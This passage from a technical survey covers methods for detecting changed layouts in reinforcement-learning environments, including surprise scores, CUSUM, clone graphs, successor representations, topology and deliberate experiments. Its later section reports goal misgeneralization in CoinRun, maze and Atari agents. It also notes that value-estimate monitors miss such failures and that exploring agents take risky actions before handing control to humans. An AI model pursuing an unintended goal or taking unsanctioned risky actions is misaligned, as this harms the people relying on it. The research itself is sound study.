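The average ratio ranged from 10 to 274 with the wrong action and from 40 to 1,246 with the wrong future, depending on the model and task. At least 99.95 per cent of the altered clips had a higher error than their originals. The wrong-action test changes no images, so it confirms that these models use the action in their predictions.

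Both tests are easier than detecting a moved doorway. A future from an unrelated clip may differ in the positions of the arm and every object, while a structural change may affect only one of them. In use, a detector also has no unaltered copy of the current transition to compare with, so it has to tell a changed transition from all the normal ones, some of which are hard to predict. Boylan and Hokamp trained models on a navigation task with an opening in a wall but did not include that task in the surprise tests.

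The codes may also omit part of the layout. One of the two models was trained to produce codes that let another network identify the action taken between two images. A linear model could predict the block's orientation from these codes with an R² of 0.51, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 for the other model's codes. Boylan and Hokamp explain that many actions have little visible effect on the block, so this training gives its orientation little weight. A detector using those codes could miss a rotation of the block.

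*Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (Khan, 2026) measured surprise in two models on video from a farm robot. One model learned from colour images, and the other also used depth images during training. The altered clips contained sudden jumps to another place, reversed motion, abrupt changes in brightness or swapped colours. Average surprise was higher on altered clips than on normal ones, by 0.067 for the first model and 0.120 for the second. On video from other outdoor environments, the differences were 0.035 and 0.099.

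These averages mix structural and appearance changes. Khan counts a stronger response to swapped colours as an improvement, even though the swap preserves the coarse layout. For a detector of changed layouts, the same response would be a false alarm. The higher averages therefore do not show that training with depth helps detect structural change.

Seen from above, an agent's trip from A to B played backwards looks like an ordinary trip from B to A. The images may be plausible in either direction, but when reversed they no longer match the recorded actions. Comparing images with actions can also reveal when a transition has become irreversible. Suppose the doorway between A and B now lets the agent into B but not back out. When the agent turns round and steps forward, the model predicts that it will return to A, so surprise is high when it stays in B.

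### Ensembles and calibrated transition models

Other detectors learn a model of transitions separately from the agent's policy. One is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which trains several networks to predict the next state. In the tests by Nasvytis and colleagues described in the first section, PEDM had a high AUROC but a long delay on the simulated arm.

The networks in an ensemble usually agree where they have plenty of training data and disagree where they have little. The agent often passed through the doorway between B and D in training, so all the networks would predict that it is open, even though it is now closed. Disagreement alone would therefore miss the change. The evidence of it is that the networks agree on a prediction that turns out to be wrong.

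PEDM detected some changes in physics much better than others. When Nasvytis and colleagues greatly altered body mass, PEDM's AUROC was 0.90 in the simulated cart task and 0.56 on the simulated arm.

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) uses five conditional variational autoencoders. Each compresses and reconstructs the next state, given the previous state as a label. The reconstruction should be accurate if that next state often followed the previous state in training. The detector does not take the action as an input because it learns the transitions that one fixed policy produces.

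To set the threshold, the method records the reconstruction errors on normal transitions and sorts them. The threshold is the error below which a chosen fraction *δ* of them fall. A new transition triggers an alarm if all five of its errors are at or above the threshold.

Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees detection of a fraction 1 − *δ* of out-of-distribution transitions, but concede that a high guaranteed detection rate also means a high false-alarm rate. If *δ* is 0.05, 95 per cent of normal errors are above the threshold. If the five networks' errors were independent, all five would be above it for 77 per cent of normal transitions.

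The guarantee is also limited because the calibration data contain only normal transitions, so they can establish only how often a normal error passes the threshold. Changed transitions pass it at least as often only if their errors tend to be at least as large. In the maze, an autoencoder might ignore the label and rebuild a plain wall accurately from the image alone. Its error at the closed doorway would then be small, and the detector could miss the change.

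The method was tested on state values in four simulated control tasks, with changes such as stronger gravity, wind, heavier parts and disturbed actions. Its average AUROC for changed environments was higher than PEDM's in all four tasks, ranging from 0.733 to 0.814, compared with 0.648 to 0.799 for PEDM. None of the tasks had a changed layout.

### Adding weak signals over time

A change may raise the score slightly at many steps without producing one that is clearly abnormal. The running total described in the first section is designed for such cases. It is known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, and follows the rule

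*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *A*ₜ − *Ā*)

where *A*ₜ is the current score and *Ā* is its average in the unchanged environment. Suppose *Ā* is 1, normal scores sometimes reach 1.7, and the alarm threshold for the total is 1.8. The environment changes after step 3:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score *A*ₜ | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
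| Total *S*ₜ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The total passes the threshold at step 8, although every individual score is within the normal range.

This version of CUSUM also drifts upwards in an unchanged environment. If the scores are independent with standard deviation *σ*, the average total after *t* steps is about 0.8*σ*√*t*, or 8*σ* after 100 steps and 80*σ* after 10,000. A threshold set on short episodes will therefore cause false alarms on longer runs. RIQN's version subtracts an extra amount at each step to limit this drift, but someone has to tune that amount for each environment.

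Nasvytis and colleagues combine CUSUM with their own detector, DEXTER. DEXTER takes the last ten states and computes many statistics for each state variable, such as its median, its number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores how unusual these statistics are. It repeatedly splits the data at random values and treats a case as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. DEXTER averages the scores over all variables and passes the result to CUSUM.

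Their main tests added random noise throughout each episode. At some point, the noise became correlated from step to step but stayed the same size, so no single reading was more unusual than before. On the cart task with noisy observations, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.81 to 0.93, while PEDM's was 0.51 to 0.62. With CUSUM, DEXTER raised the alarm after 13 to 23 steps on average, compared with 79 to 199 for PEDM.

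PEDM, however, did better than DEXTER on large, sudden disturbances. When strong random noise affected the cart's actions, PEDM's AUROC was 0.98 and DEXTER's was 0.55. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors. These tests support using CUSUM for weak signals, but they do not show how well DEXTER would detect a changed layout, because they all used state values and concerned noise or physics. DEXTER also analyses each variable separately, so it could miss a change that affects only the relation between the agent's heading and what it sees.

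### Random environments

Surprise is harder to interpret when outcomes are random. Suppose the doorway between B and D has an automatic door that opens on half of all attempts. Under a correct model, each result then has a surprise of 0.69 nats. If the door breaks and stays shut, every failed attempt has the same surprise as before. The CUSUM total therefore stays at zero, although ten failures in a row would have had a probability of less than 0.001 in the training maze.

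Detection is even worse if the door originally opened on only 30 per cent of attempts. A failed attempt then has a surprise of 0.36 nats, which is below the working door's average of 0.61. The AUROC for single attempts is 0.35, so the broken door looks more normal than the working one.

One solution is to compare two models instead of measuring surprise under one. Suppose the original model gives a failed attempt to open a door a probability of 0.5, and a second model, which assumes the door is broken, gives it 0.98. Each failure then adds ln(0.98/0.5) = 0.67 to the evidence for a broken door, and ten failures add 6.7. This works well if the designer knows what kind of change to look for, but a general detector does not have a suitable second model in advance.

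The automatic limit of Zollicoffer and colleagues can also cause false alarms here. In the earlier example with two codes, the limit for a wall was 0.35 nats. If a closed door looks like a wall, every failed attempt at the working door scores 0.69 and triggers an alarm. DreamerV2 codes have 32 parts with 32 possible values each, so this example can't be used to estimate how often the problem would occur. The definition that Prashant and colleagues use has a similar effect by design. It compares the outcome with its average in training, so it can count a highly random transition as out-of-distribution even if its probabilities have not changed.

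### Models that learn the new layout or never rely on the old one

A world model with memory can adapt to a change without further training. After the agent has seen the wall between B and D, the model may predict it correctly at the next step, in which case the surprise lasts for only one observation.

CUSUM does not solve this problem. If the average surprise is 0.10 nats, the first view of the wall adds about 3.8 to the total. If the model then gives the wall a probability of 0.98, each further view subtracts 0.08, and the total returns to zero in just under 50 steps. The total would never reach a threshold above 3.8, so the detector needs a threshold low enough to respond to the first mismatch, and it should keep the alarm on afterwards. Further training also reduces surprise, but more slowly. In the experiments by Domberg and Schildbach, much of the prediction error disappeared as the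 agent adapted.

The opposite problem arises if the model has never relied on one layout. For example, the generator described earlier picks the one unbroken inner wall at random. Before the agent has seen any of these walls, the model assigns a probability of 0.25 to a solid wall between B and D. Seeing that wall produces a surprise of 1.4 nats, but a detector that raised an alarm at this level would often do so even when the generator had not changed.

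Surprise can still detect a change that happens during an episode. Each maze has only one solid inner wall, so if the agent has already seen a solid wall between A and C, the model can predict that the doorway between B and D is open. If that doorway then closes, the surprise is high. This works for an agent trained on many layouts, as long as its memory retains what it saw in the current one.

### Small changes in pixel space

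Prediction error averaged over pixels, like an autoencoder's reconstruction error, changes little when a small object moves. In an image of 80 by 60 pixels, moving an object of 6 by 6 pixels alters 72 of the 4,800 pixels. If each changes by half the brightness range, the average difference is 0.0075, less than that from a slight blur that causes an error of 0.01 at every pixel.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested a pixel comparison that averages the error in this way. Its AUROC was only 0.281 when the agent in Kangaroo jumped to another floor, compared with 0.787 for the KL score. They also measured reconstruction error in the grid world with lava, where no threshold appeared to separate normal and changed cases. They suggest that pixel error is a poor measure of differences in meaning.

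Pixel error sometimes detects a change sooner than the KL method. When friction increased slightly for the simulated walker, the pixel method detected the change after 2.4 steps on average, compared with 17.3 for the KL method. In the first-person maze, the wall between B and D fills much of the image when the agent stands in front of it, so even a pixel comparison should show a large difference.

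## Detectors that read how places connect, and changes the agent has not reached

Surprise can fade after one observation, because a world model with memory soon starts to predict the closed doorway. A map of which places connect can keep the evidence for longer and also shows where the change is. In the four-room maze, the map would lose the link between B and D and gain one between A and C.

No study described below reports a detection rate for an unfamiliar layout. Clone-structured graphs come closest. They have distinguished rooms with the same observations in different arrangements, but all of those rooms were in the training data. The other methods are only candidates for layout detection. Researchers developed them for planning, exploration or time series, or as models of the brain.

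### Counting transitions

A transition graph has a node for each place and an edge for each move the agent can make between places. The simplest way to estimate it is to count. If the agent took action *a* in state *s* a total of *N*(*s*, *a*) times and reached *s*′ on *N*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) of them, the estimated probability is

*P̂*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = *N*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) / *N*(*s*, *a*)

A detector can keep the training counts, collect new ones and compare the two sets entry by entry.

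An agent can detect a missing edge only by trying to use it. If an attempt to go from B to D fails with probability 0.02 when the doorway is open, as in the earlier example, two failures in a row have a probability of 0.0004. An agent that has not used the doorway for a while has no evidence that it is closed. A single crossing may be enough to detect a new edge, as long as the agent knows its own location. If the agent bumped into A's lower wall 200 times in training and never got through, its chance of getting through on each attempt was almost certainly below 1.5 per cent.

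A finer map has more entries and so more chances for a false alarm. The plan with rooms three tiles wide has 39 floor tiles, which give 468 combinations of tile, heading and action. Testing each one at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about five false alarms per comparison. Dividing the 1 per cent among all 468 entries solves this, but the detector then needs three failures at the closed doorway instead of two.

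The detector should also count recent attempts separately from older ones. After 490 successes in 500 attempts, ten failures in a row lower the pooled success rate only from 98 to 96 per cent. How much an agent should rely on old experience depends on how often its surroundings change. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (2026) studies this in a grid-world foraging task, where repeated change can limit the benefit of learning a map.

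*Life, uh, Finds a Way* (2024) describes a graph-building agent in a maze whose layout did change. The mazes were random and, like the four rooms, had exactly one route between any two places. Partway through the run, the researchers swapped one maze for another. The agent built a reliable graph of the new maze, with every reported score between 0.888 and 1. These scores measure how well the agent recovered. A detector would also need a rule for when to raise an alarm.

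### Places that look alike

The agent's node is easy to identify from an overhead plan but harder to identify from first-person images, because many places look the same. If each distinct image becomes one node, all views of plain walls in the maze merge into a single node with edges to almost every other node, so closing one doorway hardly changes the graph.

George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021), in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*, solve this by giving each observation several hidden copies, called clones. All clones of "plain wall" produce the same observation, but each has its own transitions. One can therefore stand for a wall in A and another for a wall in B. The model gives a sequence of observations *x*₁ to *x*_N and actions *a*₁ to *a*_N₋₁ the probability

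*P* = Σ *P*(*z*₁) Π *P*(*z*ₙ₊₁, *a*ₙ | *z*ₙ)

where *z*ₙ is the clone at step *n* and the sum runs over every sequence of clones that fits the observations. Training alternates between estimating which clone was active at each step and adjusting the transition probabilities to match. Afterwards, the model has a probability for each clone at every step, which amounts to a belief about where the agent is.

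In one test, the model used a random walk of 50,000 steps to recover the layout of a room with 48 locations but only four different observations. It also recovered the layout of an empty room of 6 by 8 locations, where only the places near the walls looked distinctive. In a 9 by 11 room, it could not tell a few of the central locations apart.

The test most relevant to layout detection used five rooms of 5 by 5 locations. All five contained the same 25 observations in different positions, so no single observation could identify the room. George and colleagues trained one model on random walks that switched between rooms at irregular intervals, with no labels for the rooms or the switches. The model learned separate clones for each room, and its belief then identified the room during a 50-step walk. In another test, with five mazes built from the same six corner and corridor pieces, the belief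 took longer to settle after a switch because the mazes were more alike than the rooms.

To recognise a sixth, unfamiliar room, a detector would also have to notice that none of the five known rooms fit the sequence well. George and colleagues did not test this, and their observations were symbols rather than images. *Integrating cognitive map learning and active inference for planning in ambiguous environments* (2023) comes closer to images. It uses clone graphs in MiniGrid and gives each distinct view of three by three tiles its own number, so a T-shaped maze has only 17 observations. A detector using camera images would first have to sort them into groups, and it could mistake a sorting error for a changed connection.

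Clone graphs could hide a real change because they tolerate noise, which they do by giving a small probability to transitions that never occurred in training. George and colleagues trained a clone graph on four laps of a rectangular track and then lengthened the track by repeating some observations. The model treated the repeats as noise and still distinguished the laps. This matches the rat recordings the model was meant to explain, but a detector with the same tolerance might miss a longer corridor.

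The other is that a model with an uncertain estimate of the agent's position can match a new layout to a familiar place. Room A in the changed maze looks like the old D, so a model that allows any starting room can place the agent in D, and the images remain probable until the agent looks where the green square should be. If every training episode began in A, the term *P*(*z*₁) rules this out, but someone may still have moved the agent. *Learning dynamic cognitive map with autonomous navigation* tests a map-learning agent after it is moved to a random place and after it meets new obstacles. A layout detector would have to distinguish these two cases.

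Clone graphs can also help an agent after a change. When an obstacle made a planned action fail, the model of George and colleagues planned a new route from that point. *Space is a latent sequence* (2022) describes removing a blocked connection from the graph so that later plans avoid it. If a new room has a familiar layout but different observations, the model can keep its transitions and relearn only which observation belongs to each clone. An agent could therefore try to tell a change in structure from a change in appearance by relearning either the transitions or the observations alone and comparing which explains the new data better. Neither paper tests this use.

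### The successor representation

A single closed doorway can affect how often the agent reaches places several rooms away. The successor representation measures such effects. Its entry *M*(*s*, *s*′) is the expected number of visits to *s*′ for an agent that starts in *s*, with a visit after *k* steps counting as *γ*ᵏ, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. If *T* is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another in one step, then

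*M* = *I* + *γT* + *γ*²*T*² + … = (*I* − *γT*)⁻¹

where *I* is the identity matrix, which counts the starting state as a visit. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) computes *M* this way from a known or learned *T*. Some definitions leave the starting state out, including the one in Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), *Predictive representations*, a survey of the subject. With *γ* = 0.5, that doubles every entry between two different rooms.

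Suppose the agent in the four-room maze leaves each room through a randomly chosen open doorway, and *γ* is 0.5. Let *m*_A be the discounted number of visits to C from A, and likewise for the other rooms. In the training maze,

*m*_A = ½*m*_B, *m*_B = ¼(*m*_A + *m*_D), *m*_D = ¼(*m*_B + *m*_C), *m*_C = 1 + ½*m*_D

The solution has *m*_A = 2/45. In the changed maze, A has doorways to B and C, and the equations become

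*m*_A = ¼(*m*_B + *m*_C), *m*_B = ½*m*_A, *m*_C = 1 + ¼(*m*_A + *m*_D), *m*_D = ½*m*_C

which give *m*_A = 16/45, eight times as much. The complete row for an agent starting in A is:

| Discounted visits from A | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training maze | 52/45 | 28/45 | 2/45 | 8/45 |
| Changed maze | 56/45 | 14/45 | 16/45 | 4/45 |

Every entry has changed, including the one for D, although D is still two moves from A. The successor representation therefore makes the change easy to notice but does not show which doorway moved, so the transition graph is better for locating the change.

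An agent can also learn *M* without first estimating *T*. After each move from *s*ₜ to *s*ₜ₊₁, it corrects its estimate for each state *j* in proportion to the error

*δ*(*j*) = 1[*s*ₜ = *j*] + *γM*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *j*) − *M*(*s*ₜ, *j*)

Vértes and Sahani (2019), in *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments*, point out that this measures errors in predicting states instead of rewards. It could serve as a detector score. Once *M* is accurate for the training maze, the largest error on a normal move is 12/45, compared with 17/45 for a failed attempt to leave B for D and 24/45 for the first move from A to C. The margin at the closed doorway is small, and these figures assume the agent always knows which room it is in.

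When an agent learns *M* directly, *M* is also slow to reflect a new layout, because each correction affects only the state the agent has just left. Carvalho and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned two sequences of pictures, one ending in 10 dollars and the other in 1. They then relearned only the second half of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final transitions swapped. Both changes reversed which starting picture was better. A learner with a stored *M* would handle the swapped rewards but not the swapped transitions, because it never returned to the start to correct *M*. Participants coped with both changes to some extent, but did significantly better when the rewards had changed.

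A detector should therefore recompute *M* from recent transitions. *Uncertainty-Aware Transfer Across Tasks Using Hybrid Model-Based Successor Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis, 2023) does this to help agents adapt to new dynamics. *Learning Successor Features with Distributed Hebbian Temporal Memory* (2023) uses a hidden Markov model for the same purpose, so it could in principle combine the successor representation with hidden copies of places that look alike.

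*T* depends on the policy as well as the maze, which is a more serious problem. Suppose the agent in the training maze learns to go straight from A to B to D and stay at the goal. The row of *M* for A becomes 1, 1/2, 0 and 1/2. The differences from the random walk add up to 29/45, compared with 36/45 for the changed maze. A detector that compared the two matrices could easily mistake ordinary learning for a new layout. To avoid this, it can store the probability of each outcome given the action, *P̂*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), and compute both versions of *M* for the same fixed policy.

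Some models keep several maps and infer which one applies. In the approach Carvalho and colleagues describe, the prior probability of a known context is proportional to the number of steps already assigned to it, and that of a new context to a constant *α*. Suppose the agent has spent 100 steps in one context and *α* is 1. The odds against a new context are then 100 to 1. Suppose also that the old map assigns a probability of 0.02 to a failed attempt at the doorway from B to D, and a blank new map assigns 0.5, which is 25 times as high. After one failure, the probability of a new context is 20 per cent. After two failures in the same context, it is 86 per cent, and the detector could raise an alarm.

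This is an untested candidate for a detector, because the surveyed work uses it to explain how animals learn. *Better transfer learning with inferred successor maps* (2019) also keeps several maps but infers the context from rewards. A moved doorway would not affect that inference until it changed the agent's rewards.

### Connected pieces and loops

Topology describes a layout even more briefly, by features that survive stretching and bending. The simplest are the number of connected pieces, *β*₀, and the number of independent loops, *β*₁. Islambekov, Yuvaraj and Gel (2019), in *Harnessing the Power of Topological Data Analysis to Detect Change Points*, use the standard name for these counts, Betti numbers. In a graph with *V* nodes and *E* edges,

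*β*₁ = *E* − *V* + *β*₀

| Layout | Doorways | Connected pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training maze | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Changed maze | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A–C opens and B–D stays open | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B–D closes and A–C stays closed | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The training and changed mazes are both paths of four rooms, A–B–D–C and B–A–C–D respectively, so a detector that compares only their topology cannot tell them apart. It would detect either half of the change alone, because opening A–C creates a loop through all four rooms and closing B–D cuts the goal off from the start. If the start and goal were labelled, it would also detect the full change, since the start is at one end of the path in the training maze but not in the changed one.

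Persistent homology finds connected pieces and loops in a set of points, such as the positions an agent has visited. It draws a disc around each point and gradually enlarges the discs. Separate pieces merge when their discs meet, and loops appear and later fill in. A loop's persistence is the radius at which it fills minus the radius at which it appeared. A loop with high persistence probably surrounds a real obstacle, while one with low persistence may be only a gap between points.

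Thin walls make this harder because the discs soon meet across them. If the agent has visited every floor tile of the plan and all four doorways are open, the loop around the centre has a persistence of 0.91 tiles. With one doorway closed, the discs that meet across the wall create a similar loop with a persistence of 0.41 tiles. The detector therefore needs a well-chosen threshold, or a graph of rooms instead of positions.

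Islambekov and colleagues used persistent homology to detect changes in time series rather than agents. They move a short window along the series, count the connected pieces at 50 scales and pass the counts to an ordinary change detector. With one detector and a window of ten values, this reduced the average error in locating the change from 31.0 to 16.5 steps in simulated series of 200 values whose variance increased. They excluded shifts in the average because moving all the points together does not change the pieces and loops. Rotating the four-room maze does not change them either.

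*TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) shows that an agent can compute such features while it explores. The method builds on Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of visited cells, returns to one of them and explores from there. TopoExplore looks for unvisited regions surrounded by visited cells, and gives the cells along their edges a bonus that makes the agent more likely to return to them. Each failed attempt to enter a region from an edge cell reduces that cell's share of the bonus. After a fixed number of failed attempts from every edge cell, the method marks the region as sealed.

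On 189 test worlds, TopoExplore found the goal in 167 and Go-Explore in 152. Where both succeeded, TopoExplore took a median of 126,000 steps and Go-Explore took 186,000. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the version that used a graph of rooms had visited rooms surrounding an unvisited one in only 7 of 100 runs. While such a region existed, 33 to 45 per cent of the method's selections were surrounding rooms, but the final score did not improve. Another version explored simulated homes using depth images, so the approach does not require a ready-made grid.

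These results concern exploration, and Carlson did not change a layout an agent had already learned. A detector could compare the regions an agent finds sealed now with those it found sealed before. TopoExplore would be poorly suited to noticing a doorway that opens later, because the bonus for a region ends once the method marks it as sealed.

### The limit on passive detection

These methods and the detectors in the earlier sections all depend on what the agent happens to observe. A detector is passive if it does not influence the agent's actions. Suppose B–D stays open and the only change is a new doorway between A and C. An agent on its usual route leaves A for B and may turn towards A's lower wall in only 5 per cent of episodes.

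Let *q* be the fraction of episodes in which the agent meets the change, and let *f* be the false-alarm rate per episode. Episodes with an encounter can add at most *q* to the alarm rate in the changed maze, even if the detector recognises every one. Episodes without an encounter look exactly as they would in the training maze, so they can add at most *f*. Therefore

detection rate per episode ≤ *f* + *q*

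If *q* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.01, a passive detector can raise an alarm in at most 6 per cent of episodes, and its AUROC for single episodes is at most ½ + *q* − *q*²/2, or 0.549. A better encoder, world model or graph can raise these limits only if it makes more of the change visible.

Waiting helps if the change is permanent. If episodes are independent and the agent has a 5 per cent chance of encountering the change in each, the chance of at least one encounter in *n* episodes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 50 per cent after 14 episodes and 95 per cent after 59. Over those 59 episodes, however, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per episode gives a 45 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.09 per cent per episode.

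The value of *q* depends on the agent as well as the change. If B–D closes, an agent that always takes the route through B meets the change in every episode. A wider camera view raises *q*, and *q* falls if the agent explores less as it learns. Some changes cause an accident the first time the agent meets them. If a doorway now opens onto a staircase, a detector that needs the robot to go through the doorway raises the alarm too late.

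### Deliberate experiments

An agent can raise *q* by looking for changes. *GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that has learned to land an aircraft in different crosswinds and then loses an engine. It might mistake the effects for a strong crosswind and increase the fuel flow. An experienced pilot might instead turn the aircraft from side to side to find out what is wrong.

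GalilAI looks for experiments of this kind automatically. Suppose a robot has trained on blocks of different masses, always with working motors, and now fails to lift a block. Either the block is heavy, which is a familiar situation, or a motor is broken, which is not. The method has four steps:

1. From its interaction with the new environment, the agent estimates the factor that varied in training, here the mass.
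2. It selects the training environments with similar estimates, here those with heavy blocks.
3. It searches for a sequence of actions whose results divide all these environments, including the new one, into two clearly separate groups.
4. If the new environment is in a group of its own, the method declares it out-of-distribution.

The search in step 3 maximises the smallest distance between results in different groups, minus the largest distance within each group. If the block is only heavy, it behaves much like the heavy blocks from training, and no action clearly separates it from them. If a motor is broken, some action should make the block behave differently from all of them.

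Sontakke and colleagues tested GalilAI on a simulated three-fingered robot and three simulated walking bodies, with ten runs for each combination of settings. On the three-fingered robot, GalilAI detected every change in how often the sensors reported, but it detected changes in motor damping and block mass only when they were large. None of these tests produced a false alarm, but with ten runs per setting, the true false-alarm rate at any one setting could still be as high as 26 per cent.

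On the walking bodies, GalilAI detected wind relatively easily. It often missed 20 per cent changes in body mass on two of the three bodies, and changes in gravity were hard to detect when the new value was close to normal. A passive comparison method, which trained networks to predict transitions in the old and new environments and measured how much they disagreed, performed significantly worse overall. The tests on the three-fingered robot used measured positions and speeds rather than images, and both sets of tests changed physics, motors or sensors. The results are therefore evidence for deliberate experiments in general, but Sontakke and colleagues did not test GalilAI on a changed layout.

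In the four-room maze, the agent could run a useful experiment just by turning to look at A's lower wall. If it did this in one episode in five, chosen at random, *q* would rise from 0.05 to 0.24. It would then need 11 episodes instead of 59 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the new doorway. If the extra turns made those episodes 10 per cent longer, the agent would take 2 per cent more steps on average. In a large building with hundreds of doors, the agent could check only some of them, and regions that TopoExplore finds surrounded but unvisited might be a good place to start.

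GalilAI's own experiments require many more trials, because the agent has to search for a good sequence of actions by trying many of them, both in the new environment and in copies of the training environments. This is practical in a simulator but slow on a real robot.

Some experiments are also dangerous. GalilAI learned to let the body fall freely to test gravity and to do headstands to test mass. In Balloch's grid world, the agent had to step onto the lava to find out whether it had become safe. Sontakke and colleagues suggest that an agent could hand control to a human operator once it detects an unfamiliar environment, but by then the agent has already run the experiment.

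## A changed environment and a failing agent are different things to detect

If a new doorway opens between A and C in the four-room maze while B–D stays open, an agent on its usual route still reaches the goal. An alarm would correctly signal the new doorway, but it would be useless to someone who only wants to know when the agent needs help. The agent can also fail when the maze hasn't changed, for example by getting stuck in a corner.

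Most detectors in the earlier sections aim to recognise that the environment differs from training. Others aim to predict that a particular agent will fail, often by reading the internal signals that produce its actions. The two aims have four possible combinations:

| | Agent succeeds | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training layout | It follows A–B–D to the goal | It gets stuck in a corner of B |
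| Changed layout | A–C opens, and it still follows A–B–D | B–D closes, and it keeps pushing against the wall |

A detector can be perfect at detecting changed environments and poor at predicting failure, or the reverse. Suppose the agent fails 5 of 50 test episodes in the training maze and 10 of 50 in changed mazes. A detector that raises an alarm in exactly the changed mazes has an AUROC of 1 for change but only 0.60 for failure, because 40 of its 50 alarms come in successful episodes. A detector that perfectly predicts failure has an AUROC of only 0.55 for change.

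The difference shrinks if changes usually cause failure. If the agent fails in 45 of the 50 changed mazes instead of 10, the perfect change detector's AUROC for detecting failure rises to 0.90. The value of an alarm about a changed layout therefore depends on how often such changes cause agents to fail.

### Agents that keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal

Some of the best-known evidence comes from 2021 experiments with CoinRun, a platform game that generates a new level for each episode. The agent starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin always lay at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random reachable places, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers now call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment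 but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

The same thing happened in mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to reach a yellow gem and then had to choose between a red gem and a yellow star. It almost always went to the star, which matched the old goal in colour but not in shape.

A fourth experiment changed only the numbers of objects. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and every chest required a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless.

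Moving the coin or the cheese is a structural change, and these two tests isolate the effect of the goal's position well. The platforms and walls already varied in every episode, so a new arrangement of them cannot explain the failure.

These failures are hard to recognise from behaviour because the agent moves as purposefully as before. Internal signals can also be misleading, including the value estimate that many agents compute to forecast future reward. In one recorded CoinRun episode with a moved coin, this estimate rose far more when the agent approached the right-hand wall than when it approached the coin. A monitor that treated a high value estimate as a sign of success would have raised no alarm.

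Placing the coin at random in some training levels made the failure less common. Varied levels therefore help if they vary the feature that matters, here the coin's position. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2025) cites the later publication of these experiments as evidence that generated levels alone do not prevent the problem.

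### Agents that fail when a game becomes easier

An agent may score badly after a change only because the task has become harder. To rule this out, Delfosse and colleagues looked for changes that people could handle easily. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari creates the variations by overwriting values in a game's memory while the game runs.

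They tested agents on 17 of the games without further training. For comparison, at least eight people per game practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it again, followed by one variation. The table gives average scores before and after some of the changes, for people and for agents trained with DQN or PPO (proximal policy optimization), another standard learning algorithm.

| Game and change | Kind | PPO | DQN | People |
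|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | Structure | 7,225 → 357 | 4,232 → 602 | 997 → 674 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | Structure | 1,406 → 1,158 | 4,173 → 475 | 238 → 287 |
| Freeway: cars stand still | Structure | 31 → 8 | 27 → 0 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | Structure | 13,525 → 0 | 9,669 → 19 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | Structure | 18 → −15 | 19 → −15 | −15 → −12 |
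| Boxing: agent's figure is red | Appearance | 99 → −1 | 92 → −2 | −3 → −1 |

The new Ms. Pac-Man maze is the clearest change of layout. To compare losses, Delfosse and colleagues subtract the score of an agent that acts at random. With *M* for the original score, *R* for the random score, and *M*′ and *R*′ for the same scores after the change, the relative change is

((*M*′ − *R*′) − (*M* − *R*)) / |*M* − *R*|

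Random play scores 244 in the original maze and 202 in the new one. Relative to these baselines, the PPO agent lost 98 per cent of its advantage over random play, while people lost 37 per cent. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the human players may have been tired or memorised a safe route. The new maze comes from a later level of the game, which may differ in more than the position of its walls.

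The same layout change can affect two agents very differently. In Space Invaders, moving the shields three pixels to the right reduced the DQN agent's advantage over random play by 91 per cent but the PPO agent's by only 19 per cent, and the uncertainty ranges of PPO's scores before and after the move overlap. A layout-change detector should respond equally in both cases, but a failure detector should respond much more strongly to the DQN agent.

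A change can harm an agent even when it removes every danger. In the changed version of Freeway, the chicken only has to cross a road of stationary cars, but the DQN agent never gets across. Earlier work found that Pong agents use the opponent's position to estimate where the ball is. The change to Pong breaks this link, although any single image still looks like ordinary Pong.

An agent's score can fall even if the agent has not become less skilful. In Kangaroo, the player earns points both by punching monkeys and by reaching a young kangaroo. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents prefer to fight, so their score falls when there are no monkeys left to punch. The score falls because the agents pursue the wrong goal, not because they are unable to cross the level.

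### Object masks and what they leave out

Removing irrelevant detail from the image might make an agent more robust. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) tested this with OCCAM, which finds the objects in each Atari frame and blacks out everything else. OCCAM's object masks keep each object's original pixels, while its binary masks replace each object with a white rectangle, so the agent sees only positions and sizes.

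All agents in the next table learned with PPO on the original games, for 40 million frames.

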